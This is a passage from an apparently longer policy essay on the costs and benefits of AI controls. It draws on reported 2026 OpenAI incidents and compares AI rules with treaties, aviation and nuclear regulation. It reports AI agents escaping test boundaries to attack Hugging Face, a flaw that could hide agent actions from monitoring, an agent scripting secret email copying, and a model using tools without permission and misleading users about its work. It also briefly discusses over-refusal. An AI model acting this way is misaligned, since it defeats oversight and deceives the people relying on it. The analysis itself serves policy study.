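Too little control caused these delays. OpenAI already had the monitoring system, and running it on the July tests would almost certainly have cost less than pausing training for weeks. The delay also seems to have done customers little harm. They could still use the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That was between 17 and 47 days after the cancelled model would have arrived, depending on which day in October OpenAI had in mind. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's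 own figures, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a test of long professional tasks at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for the release.

The events support the claim that a developer may have to stop work when it cannot control its own models, but they do not show that buyers insist on control. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so investors had evidently not lost faith in it.

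They are also weak evidence about the risk of mass death, because nobody died and the models were running with reduced safeguards and had been instructed to attack software as part of the tests. The attack shows that agents can cross boundaries that engineers thought secure, but not how often this would happen with a released product or in a system that controls something deadly.

We also can't tell how much safer the pauses made OpenAI's models. The September escape came after the first round of improvements. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*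 (2026). On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the September run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the problem. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity within 30 minutes of the most severe alerts unless they could show the alert was false. If the September alert was one of the most severe and California is right, the new procedure failed its first serious test. No court has yet examined the claims.

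Much of what outsiders know about these events comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people see them. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called its first disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it draws attention away from the decisions of designers and managers. The objection is fair, since people at OpenAI chose to run the July tests without the usual safeguards.

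### Cures that come later

Delaying office software by a few weeks does little harm, but people could die if a medical discovery is delayed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure most of what kills them.

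Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Suppose that launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching still increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to 33%.

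People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic model, each year of waiting costs about 2.5% of the population through ordinary deaths, while safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk. His equations give these results for an initial risk of 20%:

| Remaining risk removed each year | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 20% |
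| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

Waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime if safety work is slow, and it need not last long if the work is very fast. In a more detailed version of this analysis, Bostrom finds that the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely, because researchers can learn most once they have the real system to study.

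Many readers will object to the second row, where the best choice is to accept a 19% chance of killing everyone. The model counts only people alive now. If the loss of future generations also matters, much longer waits can make sense. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for rushing ahead, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom writes that no particular policy follows from the analysis, and in an online discussion of the paper he replied that he would not endorse its moral standpoint all things considered.

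The argument is strongest against a long halt to all advanced AI. If OpenAI's 11-day pause had postponed a cure for all causes of death by 11 days, about 1.9 million people would have died in the meantime. But one company's pause delays a discovery only if nobody else makes it first, and researchers can use existing models while they wait. Requiring a human decision before a nuclear launch doesn't delay any cure. The argument is stronger against controls on biological models, because taking a month longer to find a drug may delay treatment by a month for every patient who needs it.

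Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Governments might impose it too early and find the public unwilling to accept another when it would do more good. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes, or a temporary halt might become permanent. He considers a pause by the leading developer less risky because it ends when a rival catches up, though it may be short for the same reason.

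### Rules that reach too far

A control can also do more harm than expected because people apply it beyond its original target. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Software companies therefore shipped weaker versions to foreign customers, most of whom only wanted to shop or send messages in private. In 2015, long after the government had relaxed the rule, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak encryption, and that attackers could exploit this to read supposedly secure traffic.

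Something similar could happen with AI. A developer that faces a large fine for one dangerous answer and no penalty for a thousand mistaken refusals will refuse too often, which raises *f*. Regulators can reduce this pressure by requiring developers to measure and publish both their mistaken refusals and the dangerous requests they miss.

Precise rules are harder to write for general-purpose models, because the same ability can be useful or dangerous. OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to work more independently and to keep trying when it met an obstacle. But in tests it sometimes tried to use a tool or service without the proper permission, and was more likely than earlier models to mislead users about what it had done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). Removing its persistence would have made it safer but worse at long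 jobs.

The ability to find flaws in software is also useful to both attackers and defenders. After the September escape, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. They found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many web programs use. A model unable to break into Hugging Face might not have found this flaw. Brotli's maintainers have since published corrected versions.

If developers had to remove such abilities, the loss of benefit could be large. Suppose 10% of AI's harmless benefit relies on finding software flaws, and a safeguard makes every model half as good at it. That alone would make *f* about 5%. Developers can avoid much of this loss by leaving the ability in place and restricting what a model may access. In OpenAI's own tests, its product settings had a large effect, which suggests that a model's surroundings can matter a great deal. But limits on access protect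 people only while they work, and in 2026 agents got past several of them.

### Agents and advisers

Another way to limit danger is to build systems that advise people but cannot act. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that such "tool AIs" will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents. A person who must carry out every recommendation slows the work down. An agent can also learn by trying things and seeing what happens, while an adviser has only the information it receives.

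An AI agent can be much faster than an AI that only advises people. If a person needs five minutes to carry out each recommendation, an adviser contributes to at most 96 steps in an eight-hour day, while an agent that takes a step every second completes 28,800. Google had a milder form of this problem when its staff found that applying an AI's advice on data-centre cooling took too much effort. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that developers also have a commercial reason to build agents, because customers want them. It adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, so developers who want a docile tool may not get one.

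In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would have no goals in the world. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions about them, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Researchers could use it to choose experiments. It could also estimate the chance that each of an agent's planned actions would cause serious harm, and block any above a limit that people had set. Checking actions this way would allow control at machine speed, though it would sometimes block safe actions.

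In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at the same time. A chess program, for example, is intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can do little except drive. Aguirre would use legal limits on computing power and strict liability for harm to keep developers from combining all three traits, while encouraging powerful tools that lack at least one of them.

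Gwern's argument is strongest for jobs with many quick steps, such as repairing software, and much weaker where acting is slow anyway. AlphaFold predicts protein structures but takes no action in a laboratory, yet its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. An agent could not save much time on a clinical trial that has to follow patients for three years. Commanders and national leaders also have reasons to want only advice from AI about nuclear weapons, even if an agent could act faster.

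Both proposals have a serious weakness, though. A short program can turn an adviser into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Someone would have to stop developers from doing this, and rivals would be tempted to do it, as in the race model. Limits on computing power also become less effective as engineers learn to build equally capable systems with less of it. Bengio and colleagues offered only a research plan, so nobody yet knows how much less useful a Scientist AI would be than an agent.

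### Weapons treaties that protect peaceful uses

Governments have restricted dangerous technologies before without giving up their benefits. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

The treaty's controls are strictest for chemicals with few peaceful uses. A country may hold no more than a total of one tonne of sarin and similar agents. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but manufacturers now use large amounts of it to make plastics. Its producers mostly have to declare their output and accept inspections. This keeps *f* low, and the chemical industry has grown a great deal under the treaty. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But international investigators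 concluded that Syria used sarin in 2017, four years after joining the treaty.

Like the chemical weapons ban, rules on AI can define what they prohibit by its purpose and treat things with few harmless uses more strictly. Enforcement would be harder to copy, because software is much harder to inspect than a chemical plant. Armies also lost fairly little by giving up chemical weapons, which protective suits had made less useful against well-equipped soldiers, but they expect AI to be far more useful.

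The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, affirms its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy. In return, all members except the five recognized nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, most reactors need 3% to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. The early stages take most of the effort, so a country that makes reactor fuel has already done roughly two-thirds of the work of making bomb material.

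A general-purpose AI model is more like a uranium enrichment plant than a stock of sarin, because it has both peaceful and dangerous uses. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a right to peaceful use, but this did not prevent decades of dispute over Iran's enrichment, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, while more than 30 countries use nuclear power. The treaty shows that partial control of such a technology can be worth having. But inspectors can account for uranium by the kilogram, and there is no comparable unit for an AI model's capabilities.

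### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Air travel has grown under strict safety rules, from about 310 million passengers in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Few people would fly as often at the earlier level of risk, so safety probably helped the industry grow. Cheaper fares and better engines also contributed, and these figures don't show how much each factor mattered.

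Aviation also offers a model for a narrow pause. After two crashes, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, while airlines went on flying other aircraft. OpenAI similarly kept GPT-6 Astra available when it withheld the next version. However, aviation became safe partly because the industry learned from hundreds of fatal crashes. Designers of nuclear warning systems and safeguards against epidemics cannot learn that way, so they have to learn from near misses, tests and failures in less dangerous systems.

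Civil nuclear power is the discouraging case. Its share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. Two American reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice their original budget. Such delays can lead to more deaths from air pollution. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million of these deaths between 1971 and 2009, mostly by replacing coal, and more reactors would presumably have prevented more.

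Safety rules account for only part of this stagnation. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect expenses, such as supervising labour, made up over half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation. South Korea reduced its costs by building a series of similar reactors. Accidents also held the industry back. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors for a time and Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power.

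AI developers can spread the cost of safety more widely than reactor builders can. A $100 million testing programme costs one dollar per user for a model with 100 million users, while every new reactor needs its own inspections and concrete. But delay is a bigger problem for AI. A reactor may run for 60 years, so a two-year review is a small part of its life. Developers replace their leading AI models every few months, so a model that waited two years for approval would be obsolete before anyone used it. To test strictly without long delays, regulators would have to settle the requirements before training starts and have evaluators work alongside the developer. American reactor builders often had to redo finished work because requirements changed during construction.
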